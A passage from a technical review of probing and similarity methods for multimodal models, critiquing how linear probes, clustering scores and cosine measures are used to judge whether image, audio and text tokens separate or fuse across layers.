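A sweep would need careful controls, because a probe can reach 100% for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text model, Qwen3-14B, represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abduction means finding the best explanation for observations). They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning, and trained a probe to identify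 a question's benchmark from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40.

Here "deductive" and "from the LogiQA benchmark" are the same label, so the probe could be detecting either one. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject, and the abductive one has two answer options per question while the others have four. With the abductive benchmark removed, the probe still separated the remaining two almost perfectly, so it didn't need the number of options to tell them apart.

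They then tried to remove the format from the hidden states. They used a regression to predict each question's hidden state $h$ from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then trained a new probe on the residual $r = h - \hat h$. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the separation entirely.

That goes further than the evidence allows. A regression on the benchmark's name subtracts each benchmark's average hidden state. Since benchmark and kind of reasoning coincide, this leaves all three kinds of reasoning with nearly the same average, and a logistic probe can't do much better than chance on such classes. Accuracy would therefore have collapsed even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove real signal and suggest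 leaving out the benchmark's name in future work. In a separate test, they found that pushing hidden states from one kind of reasoning toward another worked no better than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions, too few to settle much. The study does establish that this experimental design cannot distinguish reasoning from format, and many probing studies use the same design.

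Modality probes are an extreme case of this design because a token's modality coincides with the component that produced its vector, and often with its position and neighboring tokens. Regressing out the component would reduce a modality probe's accuracy to about 50% in any model, fused or not. A probe that relies on any of these cues still identifies modality correctly, but its accuracy is not evidence of how the model processes the token.

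### How to run a modality probe across layers

The training sample should contain a few tokens from each of many inputs, with equal numbers from each modality. Using the same tokens at every layer makes the layers comparable. The sample should exclude marker tokens and the fixed wording of the prompt, since a probe could learn to recognize those individually. If possible, it should also contain more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. Hua and colleagues trained on about 267 vectors at a time, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so only their held-out accuracy is informative.

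Each image or document should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Other probing studies apply the same rule to different units. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) splits its data by question. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of speech models, keeps inputs that share audio together when it resamples. It also computes feature centering and scaling within each training fold, so that no test data leaks into the probe.

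A split by image doesn't show that the probe works on other kinds of images, so it should also be tested on a dataset that it never trained on. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) includes a probing experiment on a text model in which the probe fitted its training set perfectly, even though the set had many more examples than there were dimensions. Accuracy was 95% on ordinary test data but between 64% and 75% on test data from a different distribution.

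There is evidence that a modality probe could have this problem particularly in early layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the direction between the average text state and the average image state in Qwen3-VL-8B, once with images of random pixels and once with real photographs. The two directions were almost identical in the ninth layer (cosine similarity 0.999) but much less similar in the first (0.29). Sampling noise doesn't explain the mismatch, because directions computed from two halves of the photographs agreed closely. The "image direction" in the first layer therefore depended heavily on which images they used. They didn't test a classifier, so these results don't establish whether one trained on photographs would still classify random pixels correctly.

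Training a probe on shuffled labels catches mistakes such as unbalanced classes or a flawed test procedure. It can't show how much a probe relies on memorizing inputs, because no probe can predict a held-out token's random label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced a more demanding control, the control task, which gives each word a random label and keeps that label at every occurrence. A probe can predict these labels for new occurrences only by memorizing words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If accuracy is high but selectivity is low, the probe may just be memorizing words.

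Image codes in a model like Chameleon can be given fixed random labels in the same way. LLaVA's patches have no fixed vocabulary, but one could give each photograph a random label and test whether the probe recovers it from patches left out of training. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022) tests probes for word meaning in a related way. It replaces the target word vectors with random ones or shuffles them between words, and interprets the large drop in performance as high selectivity.

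When images always come before text, a probe could identify image tokens by their position alone. Text should come first in half of the inputs, and a probe trained on one order should also work on the other. Hua and colleagues used both orders when they tested the models' answers. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* swaps the order of two spoken utterances in 4,096 pairs of inputs, keeping the question and layout fixed, to test whether the decoded information follows the utterance or stays with the position.

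Zhang and colleagues found that, in one version of the Janus-Pro model's input, the average image vector had a length of 131 in the first layer and the average text vector had a length of 14. A linear probe can't compute a vector's length, but it can use this difference if image vectors share a direction, because making them ten times longer moves their average ten times farther from the origin. To test whether the probe relies on length, one can scale every hidden state to length one, as *Beyond Text-Dominance* does, and retrain the probe.

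Standardizing each coordinate, unlike rescaling every token to the same length, leaves longer tokens longer than the others. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) standardizes because large vectors otherwise dominate the fitting and accuracy reflects their scale. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiang and colleagues, who found that speech and text representations were similar in direction but different in magnitude. A speech-text probe might therefore lose much of its accuracy if tokens were rescaled to the same length. Hua and colleagues' cosine similarities ignore length, so at layer 0 the image and caption tokens in their models also differ in direction.

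At layer 0, dropping the marker tokens from the sample is enough to remove their influence on the probe. From layer 1 on, ordinary tokens can pick up information from nearby markers through attention, and Hua and colleagues found in other experiments that they do. A sweep across layers should therefore include inputs with the markers removed or replaced by arbitrary labels such as "Dax:" and "Wug:".

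Photographs and captions differ in content as well as modality, so a probe trained to distinguish them might be detecting written language or blue sky. A good check would be to train a modality probe on photographs and ordinary text, then test it on pictures of text. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) gives vision encoders such pictures, varying the font, size and layout of the same words. If the probe labels them "image", it relies on how the tokens entered the model, and if it labels them "text", it relies on content. The label at layer 0 would almost certainly be "image", but it could change in later layers.

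Researchers often report the layer where a probe does best. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) calls it exploratory to pick that layer from the peak of an accuracy curve. It contrasts this with nested selection, in which researchers choose the layer on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another.

### Comparing layers when every probe scores 100%

A careful sweep of modality probes could easily show 100% accuracy at every layer. Zhang and colleagues got this result with a different label, training probes on Chameleon-7B to distinguish text prompts about navigation from ones about true-or-false logic. Accuracy was 1.000 in every fold at all 32 layers. They attribute this to vocabulary, since one task is full of words like "left" and "forward" and the other of "True" and "and". When they removed a single direction from the hidden states, however, the effect on navigation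 answers depended strongly on the layer and peaked in the sixth, which could not have been predicted from the uniform probe accuracy.

Accuracy levels off near 100%, so it barely registers further increases in the separation between modalities. In the Gaussian model, the best accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread. If a probe classifies 400 independent test tokens without an error, its true error rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, which requires a $\Delta$ of at least 4.9. A layer where $\Delta$ is 5 and a layer where it is 50 would probably have almost the same accuracy.

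A rising curve would also need a different explanation from the usual one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes of this kind and found that linear separability increased steadily with depth. Their probes predicted the label that the network had to output, and they explained the increase as an indirect effect of training, which forces the last layer to make the classes separable. Training doesn't force the last layer to separate modalities, which are already separable in the input.

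**Margin.** One solution is to report $\Delta$ itself, or the distance between the averages along the probe's direction divided by the spread along it, measured on held-out tokens. Dividing by the spread is essential. In Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the average text and image states was 19 to 37 in the first six layers and at least 786 from the seventh layer on. If the spread of the tokens grew by the same factor, the probe's task would be no easier in the later layers.

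The probe's training loss is a poor substitute for the margin. When a boundary separates the training data completely, scaling up $w$ and $b$ always reduces the logistic loss, so its final value depends on the regularization and on when training stops.

Any linear probe uses only one direction, $w$, so counting the directions that encode modality requires some other restriction. Zhang and colleagues fixed the direction in advance as the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector in Chameleon's vocabulary. They projected each hidden state onto this direction and trained a probe on the resulting number. Its accuracy varied across layers where a probe trained on the full hidden state always scored 1.000.

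Alternatively, one can order directions by how much the tokens vary along them, ignoring the modality labels, and count how many a probe needs to reach 99% accuracy. If modality is the largest difference between tokens, the first direction is enough. Based on Hua and colleagues' cosines at layer 0, the difference between the two modalities' averages accounts for roughly $0.62^2/4 \approx 0.10$ of a total variance of about 0.88, or 11%. That is a large share for one direction among thousands, and unlike accuracy, it has room to rise or fall in later layers.

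**Description length** is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Without a probe, the labels for 1,024 tokens take one bit each. With a probe, the sender transmits the first 16 labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use its predictions to compress the next 16 labels, retrain on all 32, and continue, doubling the total each time until all the labels are sent. If the probe gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

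If 16 examples are enough for the probe to give every correct label a probability of 99%, the remaining 1,008 labels take about 15 bits to encode, for a total of 31. If the probe performs at chance until it has been trained on 512 examples, the total is about 520 bits. Both probes end up with perfect accuracy, but modality is much easier to learn from the first set of hidden states.

To test transfer between layers, one trains a probe at one layer and tests it at another, refitting only the threshold. If a layer-0 probe still works at layer 20, the difference between modalities present at the input has probably survived in the residual stream. If it fails but a new probe trained at layer 20 succeeds, the layers in between have changed how the modalities' hidden states differ. Layer 7 of PaliGemma is one place to look for such a failure, since Shanbhag and colleagues found that text tokens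 changed drastically there while image tokens barely changed.

Nobody seems to have tested a layer-0 modality probe on later layers, but results from Zhang and colleagues hint at the outcome. In Chameleon-7B, the modality directions calculated from the vocabulary and from sixth-layer hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.19 to 0.25. Most of the difference between image and text states in the sixth layer therefore lay outside the original direction. Part of the mismatch may come from the calculation, because the vocabulary average counts rare and common tokens equally, while the hidden states came from real inputs. A layer-0 probe might still classify every sixth-layer token correctly, because a fifth of a very large distance can be enough to separate the modalities. A transfer test should therefore report the margin as well as the accuracy.

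## Similarity and clustering measurements of how far the modalities separate

Most published evidence about whether image and text tokens move closer together from layer to layer comes from measures that don't require a trained classifier. Some of these measures group hidden states into clusters and check whether the clusters match the modalities. Others compute angles between image and text vectors. The results differ a lot between models, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hidden states.

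### Splitting tokens into two clusters

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) compared the single-stream UNITER with the two-stream LXMERT. They gave each model a caption and an image represented by roughly 36 detected regions, then ran k-means on that pair's hidden states at a single layer. To keep tokens close to their centers, k-means places two centers among the tokens, assigns each token to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its tokens, and repeats until nothing changes. It does not use the modality labels.

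To score the clusters they used normalized mutual information (NMI). If $C$ is a token's modality and $K$ is its cluster, a common version is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;K)}{H(C)+H(K)},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I(C;K)$ is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about the modality. An NMI of 1 means that the two clusters are exactly the regions and the words, and an NMI of 0 means that the clusters reveal nothing about modality. With equally many regions and words, an NMI of 0.41 would correspond to k-means putting about 14% of the tokens in the wrong cluster, and an NMI of 0.20 to about 24%.

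In UNITER on Flickr30k, the average NMI was 0.36 after layer 0 (the first of 12), 0.41 after layer 3, 0.38 after layer 7, and 0.20 after layer 11. On the Visual Genome dataset, it fell slowly from 0.25 to 0.16. For LXMERT, Cao and colleagues measured only the last five layers, because the two modalities don't interact before then. On Flickr30k, the NMI rose from 0.42 to 0.75 over the first four of these layers, then dropped to 0.43 in the fifth. The pattern was similar on Visual Genome, where the NMI rose from 0.43 to 0.78 and then dropped to 0.57.

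Cao and colleagues call this a measure of "fusion degree" and read a low NMI as a high degree of fusion. Results from LXMERT contradict that reading if fusion means information transfer. In each of the five layers they measured, cross-attention updates each modality using vectors from the other, yet the clusters matched the modalities increasingly well through the first four. Cao and colleagues suggest that this happens because LXMERT applies different weights to images and text. That is plausible, but it would mean that NMI depends on something other than how much information the modalities have exchanged. The reading is more defensible if fusion means alignment, since image regions and words in LXMERT became easier to tell apart.

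NMI also depends on the length of the caption. Suppose a pair has $n_I$ regions and $n_T$ words, and their average hidden states are a distance $\delta$ apart. Splitting the tokens by modality reduces the total squared distance to the centers by

$$\frac{n_I\, n_T}{n_I+n_T}\,\delta^2.$$

With 36 regions and 12 words, that is $9\delta^2$. With 6 words it is about $5\delta^2$, while the benefit of splitting the regions among themselves stays the same. So k-means is less likely to separate the modalities when the caption is short, even if the hidden states are just as far apart. Visual Genome has shorter captions than Flickr30k, and UNITER's NMI was lower on Visual Genome at every layer. LXMERT's wasn't, so caption length can't be the only influence.

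K-means finds whichever split removes the most variation, and this need not be modality. Take four tokens with two coordinates each, where the first coordinate encodes color and the second encodes modality:

| Token | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Yellow patch | $(10, 1)$ |
| Blue patch | $(-10, 1)$ |
| Word "yellow" | $(10, -1)$ |
| Word "blue" | $(-10, -1)$ |

If k-means groups the tokens by color, the centers are $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$. Every token is 1 away from its center, and the squared distances add up to 4. If it groups them by modality, the centers are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, every token is 10 away, and the squared distances add up to 400. K-means therefore groups the tokens by color. Each cluster contains one patch and one word, so the NMI with modality is 0, the lowest possible score. A linear probe with $w=(0,1)$ and $b=0$ still classifies the modality of all four tokens correctly.

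If k-means separates the modalities, a linear probe can too, because two-center k-means divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between the centers, and the probe can use the same boundary. A high NMI is therefore good evidence that modality is linearly recoverable, at least within one image-caption pair, but a low NMI is not evidence against it. For example, UNITER's NMI after the first layer was only 0.36, but a probe would probably identify the modality easily there because type embeddings mark each token's modality at the input.

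NMI therefore can't distinguish between at least two explanations for UNITER's later decline. The offset between regions and words may shrink in the last four layers, where nearly all of the drop on Flickr30k occurs, or it may stay the same while the tokens come to differ more in other ways.

### Angles and norms inside language models

Most work on newer models uses cosine similarity. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) studied frozen language models that received images, video or audio through a small trained mapping module. One group of models paired Vicuna with encoders that had never been trained to match text, and another consisted of LLaVA-1.5 variants. For most comparisons, they averaged an example's image tokens and caption tokens separately after each layer, then took the cosine similarity between the two averages.

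Text was similar to text, and images from the same dataset were similar to each other, but the cosine similarity between images and text was only about 0.1 in the Vicuna models and about 0.15 in one LLaVA variant. Images, video and audio also had low similarity to one another in the Vicuna models. Shukor and Cord conclude that each modality occupies its own narrow cone inside the language model. Their finding extends the cone effect from pairs of encoders to a single stack of shared layers.

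Perceptual tokens (images, video and audio) also had much larger norms than text tokens, throughout the Vicuna models and in the early layers of the LLaVA variant. Their direction changed less from layer to layer than that of text tokens, which changed drastically at the start.

The difference in norm may partly explain the difference in rate of change. If a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 10 to a vector of length 10, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.71. If the original vector has length 100, the cosine is 0.995. So perceptual tokens could appear more stable just because their vectors are longer. Shanbhag and colleagues also measured the length of each layer's update in PaliGemma, a measure that avoids this problem. Image and text tokens followed fairly similar curves, with a large update in the first layer, small ones through layer 6 and a steep rise in the last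 three layers. Text tokens changed much more than image tokens only in layer 7 and the final layer. This suggests that image tokens are less static than their cosines imply.

Shukor and Cord found much higher similarity in the vectors that the layers compute before adding them to the residual stream. The image-text cosine between these vectors reached 0.45 in Vicuna and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant, and was highest right after attention. They describe the layers as steering the cones toward each other, and call the result implicit multimodal alignment.

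High similarity right after attention can also arise without shared content. If most positions attend to the same few tokens, they receive nearly the same update, whatever they represent. Transformers often concentrate attention on the first few tokens of a sequence, which researchers call attention sinks. Comparing the updates for matched and mismatched image-caption pairs would help distinguish this effect from shared content.

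Modalities can also occupy separate cones while using many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord ranked the language model's weights by a score that combines each weight's size with the activations flowing into it, and kept the top-ranked weights for each task. The overlap between two tasks, measured as shared weights divided by all weights in either set, was 0.69 for two visual question-answering datasets, 0.67 for visual questions and audio captions, and 0.65 for visual questions and text-only captions. Part of this overlap comes from the method, since a weight's size is the same for every input. But changing the modality barely lowered the overlap, and weights chosen for one modality usually worked for another with a small loss in performance.

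Models with higher image-text similarity also did better on benchmarks and hallucinated less. This evidence comes from successive checkpoints of one model and a few variants of LLaVA-1.5. Similarity and performance both improve during training, so the correlation doesn't establish that greater similarity causes better performance.

### When a cosine of 0.91 leaves two clusters

The cosine between two averages can differ considerably from the average cosine between tokens, because averaging cancels much of what is particular to each token and leaves what the tokens share. For the layer-0 tokens that Hua and colleagues sampled, the cosine between averages is about 0.11 and the average cosine is about 0.020. Cosines from papers that average at different stages are therefore not comparable.

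A recent experiment at a much larger scale shows how misleading the cosine between averages can be. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter text-only language model, by training a 50-million-parameter adapter while keeping the encoder and language model frozen. The cosine between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, the last one. The paper describes the image tokens as merging into the text tokens' subspace.

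They also plotted the tokens using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the tokens vary most. Image and text tokens formed two clusters at the input. These moved closer together with depth and began to overlap by layer 77, but were still "largely separable". The plots cover 31 images and the cosines only 18, so the exact numbers could change with more data. Still, the tokens must be at least as separable in the full space as in the plots, because a linear probe can use the plotted directions and all the others.

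These results are compatible because the cosine between averages can rise without the difference between the modalities getting any smaller. Write the average image state as $s+\tfrac12 m$ and the average text state as $s-\tfrac12 m$, where $s$ is what the modalities share, $m$ is the difference between them, and the two are orthogonal. Then

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\tfrac14\lVert m\rVert^2}.$$

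If $m$ stays fixed at length 2 while the length of $s$ grows from 1.02 to 4.6, the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.91, which matches the whole rise in GLM-5.2. If the spread of the tokens around their averages also stays the same, a linear probe is exactly as accurate at the end as at the start. A layer that adds one constant vector to every position would have this effect. This would fit the plots, but whether GLM-5.2 does it is unknown.

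Lee and colleagues also show why cosines need a baseline. For each image token at the input, they found the most similar word vector in the vocabulary. The cosine averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors with the same norms, so by this measure the image tokens were barely closer to words than random vectors were.

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* plots image and text tokens along the first three PCA directions in models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B. When the image tokens were part of the input sequence, as in LLaVA, the two modalities formed separate cones in the middle layers and converged by the last layers. The plots wouldn't show a difference outside those three directions, so a linear probe could still separate the modalities perfectly where they appear to converge.

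### Models that keep the clusters apart

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared native multimodal models with models built on an already trained language model, using hidden states from 10,000 Flickr30k image-caption pairs with either the image or the captions first. The median cosine similarity between image and text, computed at each layer, stayed below 0.10 in both sizes of Chameleon and fell from 0.2 to 0 in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, an encoder-based model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

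They then clustered the hidden states with a method that, unlike k-means, doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. It estimates how densely tokens are packed around each point, treats the densest points as cluster centers, and merges neighboring clusters when the dip in density between them could be noise. Their score was homogeneity,

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1-\frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)},$$

where $H(C\mid K)$ is the uncertainty about a token's modality that remains once its cluster is known. A score of 1 means that every cluster contains only one modality. Unlike NMI, homogeneity doesn't penalize a method for dividing one modality into many clusters. Four clusters of equal size, two with only images and two with only text, have a homogeneity of 1 but an NMI of 0.67.

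Homogeneity was 1 at every layer of Chameleon and Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers. Three other models that started from a language model (Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U) also had mixed clusters in their late layers.

A homogeneity of 0.6 can occur even when most clusters are dominated by one modality. If there are equally many image and text tokens, the score would be 0.6 if every cluster were 92% one modality and 8% the other. It would also be 0.6 if 40% of the tokens were in evenly mixed clusters and the rest were in pure ones. We can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth.

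Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons for the complete separation in Chameleon and Emu3. These models generate images as well as text, they were trained from scratch, and their image tokenizers capture local appearance more than meaning. Image generation alone can't explain the separation, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and their modalities mix. Chameleon and Emu3 share the other two properties, so the study's data can't separate their effects.

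Despite this separation, Chameleon can caption photographs and answer questions about them. The image information reaches the text mainly through the token that marks the end of the image. So information can pass from image to text even when the clusters are pure at every layer. This is probably the clearest real example of why the two senses of fusion need to be distinguished.

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* provides similar evidence from a controlled comparison of several designs trained on the same data. One design placed image tokens in the input sequence. Another kept them out of the sequence and used a separate connector at each layer to supply them to the text positions' attention. The second design's image vectors stayed separate from the text vectors at every layer, at least in the three PCA directions. Even so, this design scored close to the first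 on most benchmarks and sometimes higher.

The model fell well behind on reading text in images and on video. The paper attributes this mainly to its image tokens never attending to one another, and hypothesizes that convergence toward text also helps with reading. The experiment can't test that hypothesis, because the design changes both the attention between image tokens and their convergence toward text.

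### Small regions where image and text mix

An average over all tokens, or one score per layer, can hide mixing that happens only in parts of the space. *Through the LENS* looks for such mixing by dividing each layer's hidden states into 8,192 neighborhoods. It models a hidden state in neighborhood $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the center, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which tokens in that neighborhood vary, $z$ gives the token's position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each token goes to the neighborhood that most probably produced it. Since a photograph has far more tokens than its caption, the researchers took equal numbers of image and text tokens from each pair, up to ten of each. The table counts the mixed neighborhoods, where neither modality reaches 80%.

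| Model | Earlier layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0 mixed (layer 8) | 55 mixed (layer 16) | 472 mixed (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 mixed (layer 9) | 61 mixed (layer 18) | 128 mixed (layer 27) |

Mixing increases with depth in LLaVA-1.5, as Serra and colleagues report for LLaVA-OneVision. In Qwen3-VL it starts high, nearly disappears and then partly returns. The largest count in the table, 472, is less than 6% of the neighborhoods, so more than 94% of them belong mostly to one modality at every layer listed. The paper describes LLaVA's pattern as "progressive late fusion", but at layer 29 a token's modality could usually still be inferred from its neighborhood.

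*Through the LENS* attributes the early mixing in Qwen3-VL to the extra encoder features that DeepStack injects. This explanation is untested, and it isn't obvious why adding visual features to image tokens would make them more like text. The models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so a version of Qwen3-VL trained without DeepStack would be a better test. The table covers only three layers per model, so the true curves could have more turns than it shows.

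The two general patterns are fairly robust to the settings. Both held when the researchers varied the 80% threshold between 70% and 90%. In LLaVA-1.5, the increase with depth also held when they changed the number of neighborhoods and the number of directions per neighborhood. The actual counts are much less meaningful, because the share of mixed neighborhoods rose with fewer, larger neighborhoods and with a stricter standard for purity.

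Some of the mixed neighborhoods have a recognizable subject. One in LLaVA-1.5 contained pictures of rockets and words from captions about launches, and one in Qwen3-VL contained both pictures of polar bears and text about them. Another in Qwen3-VL was labeled as the word "so" in various contexts, which is hard to interpret as a concept shared with images. The number of mixed neighborhoods is therefore only a rough estimate of the number of shared concepts.

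*LatentLens* (2026) found a similar unevenness with nearest neighbors. It measured the cosine similarity between each image token at layer 16 and the nearest text representation. In models that combined the CLIP image encoder with LLaMA3-8B or Qwen2-7B, the similarities had two peaks, at around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4, and an average would have fallen between them. The paper suggests that the more text-like tokens show the main objects and the others show background. Models that used the SigLIP image encoder instead tended to have a single peak.

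Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of at least 786 between the average text and image states in Qwen3-VL-8B. By that measure, the modalities are very far apart at layer 9, where *Through the LENS* found the most mixing.

A few extremely long vectors could explain why these results seem to conflict. If one text token in twenty had a norm of 16,000, it could move the text average by 800 even if all the others were close to image tokens. Shukor and Cord found both text and image tokens with massive norms in their models. Neighborhood counts are less sensitive to such outliers because each token counts once, and *Through the LENS* also leaves out special tokens. Comparing medians, or rescaling each token before averaging, would show whether outliers are responsible.

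### Why the measures disagree

The four color tokens from the k-means example are enough to produce almost any answer:

| Measure | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| NMI with two k-means clusters | 0 | Complete mixing |
| Cosine between a patch and the word for its color | 0.98 | Near-identity |
| Average cosine over all image-text pairs | −0.01 | Unrelated directions |
| Cosine between the average patch and the average word | −1 | Opposite directions |
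| Homogeneity with two clusters | 0 | Complete mixing |
| Homogeneity with four clusters | 1 | Complete separation |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | Complete separation |

All of these results are correct. Color is the largest difference between the tokens, so it determines the two clusters and dominates the cosines between individual tokens. Averaging cancels out color and leaves only modality, so the averages point in opposite directions. A probe can separate the modalities using only the direction that encodes modality, however small the difference along it.

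The homogeneity scores depend on the size of the clusters. If two patches and two words are grouped into two clusters, each containing a patch and a word, both clusters are mixed. If the same tokens are split into four clusters, every cluster is pure because it contains only one token. This effect of size may also explain why larger neighborhoods produced more mixing in *Through the LENS*.

Cosine similarity and clustering can also disagree because of token norms. Multiplying both patch vectors by ten, to $(100,10)$ and $(-100,10)$, leaves every cosine between individual tokens unchanged. But k-means now does best by giving one patch its own cluster and grouping the other three tokens together, which raises the NMI from 0 to 0.34. Serra and colleagues added clustering to their cosine analysis partly because it takes norms into account. A pure cluster can therefore reflect a difference in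 length between image and text tokens as well as a difference in direction.

The criteria for mixing also differ widely. If every neighborhood in a model were 80% one modality and 20% the other, with the two equally common overall, homogeneity would be only 0.28, which indicates a lot of mixing. *Through the LENS* would count none of those neighborhoods as mixed. Its low counts and the drop to 0.6 in LLaVA-OneVision may therefore differ less than they appear to, though the models are not the same.

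Some measures deliberately ignore part of the hidden state. *MaLoRA* (2025) measures the gap between modalities in the key vectors, which attention heads use to decide which positions to attend to. It scales every key to length one and takes the distance between the average image key and the average text key:

$$G = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N_I}\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\lVert k_i\rVert} - \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_j \frac{k_j}{\lVert k_j\rVert} \right\rVert, \qquad 0\le G\le 2.$$

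Measuring $G$ on the keys is useful for studying attention, because a head can't use a modality offset to select which tokens to attend to if the key matrix $W_K$ maps that offset to zero. A probe on the hidden states would still find the offset. But a small $G$ doesn't mean that a probe on the keys would fail. If the keys of each modality point in many directions, both averages are short, so the distance between them is small. With a $G$ of 0.2 and the remaining variation spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe could still be about 99.9% accurate.

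Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same tokens, for example from different layers, by checking whether tokens that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* used it instead of cosine similarity because rotating or rescaling a whole set doesn't change the result. The paper applied CKA to each modality separately and found that text tokens changed most in the early layers and image tokens in the later ones. CKA within one modality is a reasonable way to study how its content is reorganized, but it can't detect a constant offset from the other modality, because the calculation first subtracts each set's average and so removes any vector added to every token.

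A more basic limitation of most of these measures is that they don't test whether an image and a text with the same content are more similar than an image and a text with different content. If every hidden state acquires the same large component, the cosine between averages rises, but photographs of dogs become more similar to the word "dog" and to the word "mortgage" by about the same amount. Measuring alignment requires comparing matching pairs with mismatched ones.

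*Through the LENS* tests whether representations of the same class match across different forms of input. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers used a photograph, a picture of the written class name, and the name as ordinary text. They averaged the token representations for each and checked how often the most similar item in another form belonged to the same class. In several comparisons at middle layers, ordinary cosine similarity between hidden states found the right class only 0.4–0.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

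They then described each token by its probability of belonging to each neighborhood and its position within it. Using cosine similarity between these descriptions, they got a success rate above 27% in the same comparisons. In layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, matching photographs to pictures of their class names improved from 14.9% to 48.6%, although the method had never been trained to match images with text. LLaVA-1.5 remained below 5% on this task, so the method doesn't work well in every model.

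The improvement at middle layers is surprising, because fewer than 1% of the neighborhoods there count as mixed. But under the 80% rule, a neighborhood that is 85% text counts as text even if it contains image tokens with related content. Much of the shared content in these layers may therefore be in neighborhoods that the same paper classifies as single-modality.

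## Probes for content: what early layers do with image, audio and text tokens

A modality probe doesn't show how much processing a token has already had. Image tokens in an early layer could differ from the text tokens around them because they still resemble raw pixels, or because they already encode the objects in the picture. To find out which, researchers train probes on content, such as the object in a photograph, and compare their accuracy from layer to layer.

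### Thirty-one concepts in pictures and sounds

Ogata and Nakashima matched ImageNet photographs with recordings from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. This gave them 31 concepts that occur in both, such as cows, sirens and door knocks, with 40 photographs and 40 recordings of each. They trained their probes on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The table gives the results for encoder-free models.

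| Model and input | Accuracy at layer 0 | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, images | 8.4% | 95.5% (layer 21) |
| EVE, images | 23.5% | 92.6% (layer 23) |
| Fuyu, images | 9.7% | 91.3% (layer 32) |
| Gemma 4 12B, audio | 5.2% | 87.7% (layer 6) |

In models with encoders, accuracy was already high at layer 0, at 94.2% for images in Qwen3-VL and 96.8% for sounds in Qwen2-Audio. Gemma 4 12B needed about 20 layers to match Qwen3-VL's layer 0 accuracy. In Chameleon, which receives discrete image codes, accuracy started low, peaked at layer 8 and then declined. Ogata and Nakashima conclude that the early layers of encoder-free and discrete-token models perform the function of the missing encoder, and they call these layers a virtual encoder.

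Part of the contrast at layer 0 comes from the way they averaged hidden states over positions. In Gemma 4 12B, the layer-0 vector for patch $t$ is roughly $Wx_t + p_t$, where $x_t$ contains the pixels and $p_t$ encodes the position. Leaving out normalization, the average over $N$ patches is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (W x_t + p_t) = W\bar{x} + \bar{p}.$$

When patches are averaged before probing, the probe receives only the average patch, which for most photographs is a blur in the picture's overall color. Averaging destroys even more of the information in audio, because each slice starts at a different point in the sound wave's cycle and positive and negative samples mostly cancel. Accuracy at layer 0 will almost certainly be near chance, even though the patches or slices together still contain most of the original information.

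Averaging loses much less information from an encoder's vectors, because attention inside the encoder has already spread information about the whole image across positions. The rise to 95.5% is still good evidence that processing in the first 21 layers makes the concept recoverable from an average. Running the same probes on a copy of Gemma with random weights would show how much of the rise depends on training.

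Probe accuracy for audio in Gemma fell to 36.1% by the last layer, while in Qwen2-Audio it stayed above 97%. Gemma may still have had the content by then, either copied to other positions or in a form that a linear probe can't read from an average. The recordings were environmental sounds, so results for speech could differ.

### Resemblance to dedicated encoders

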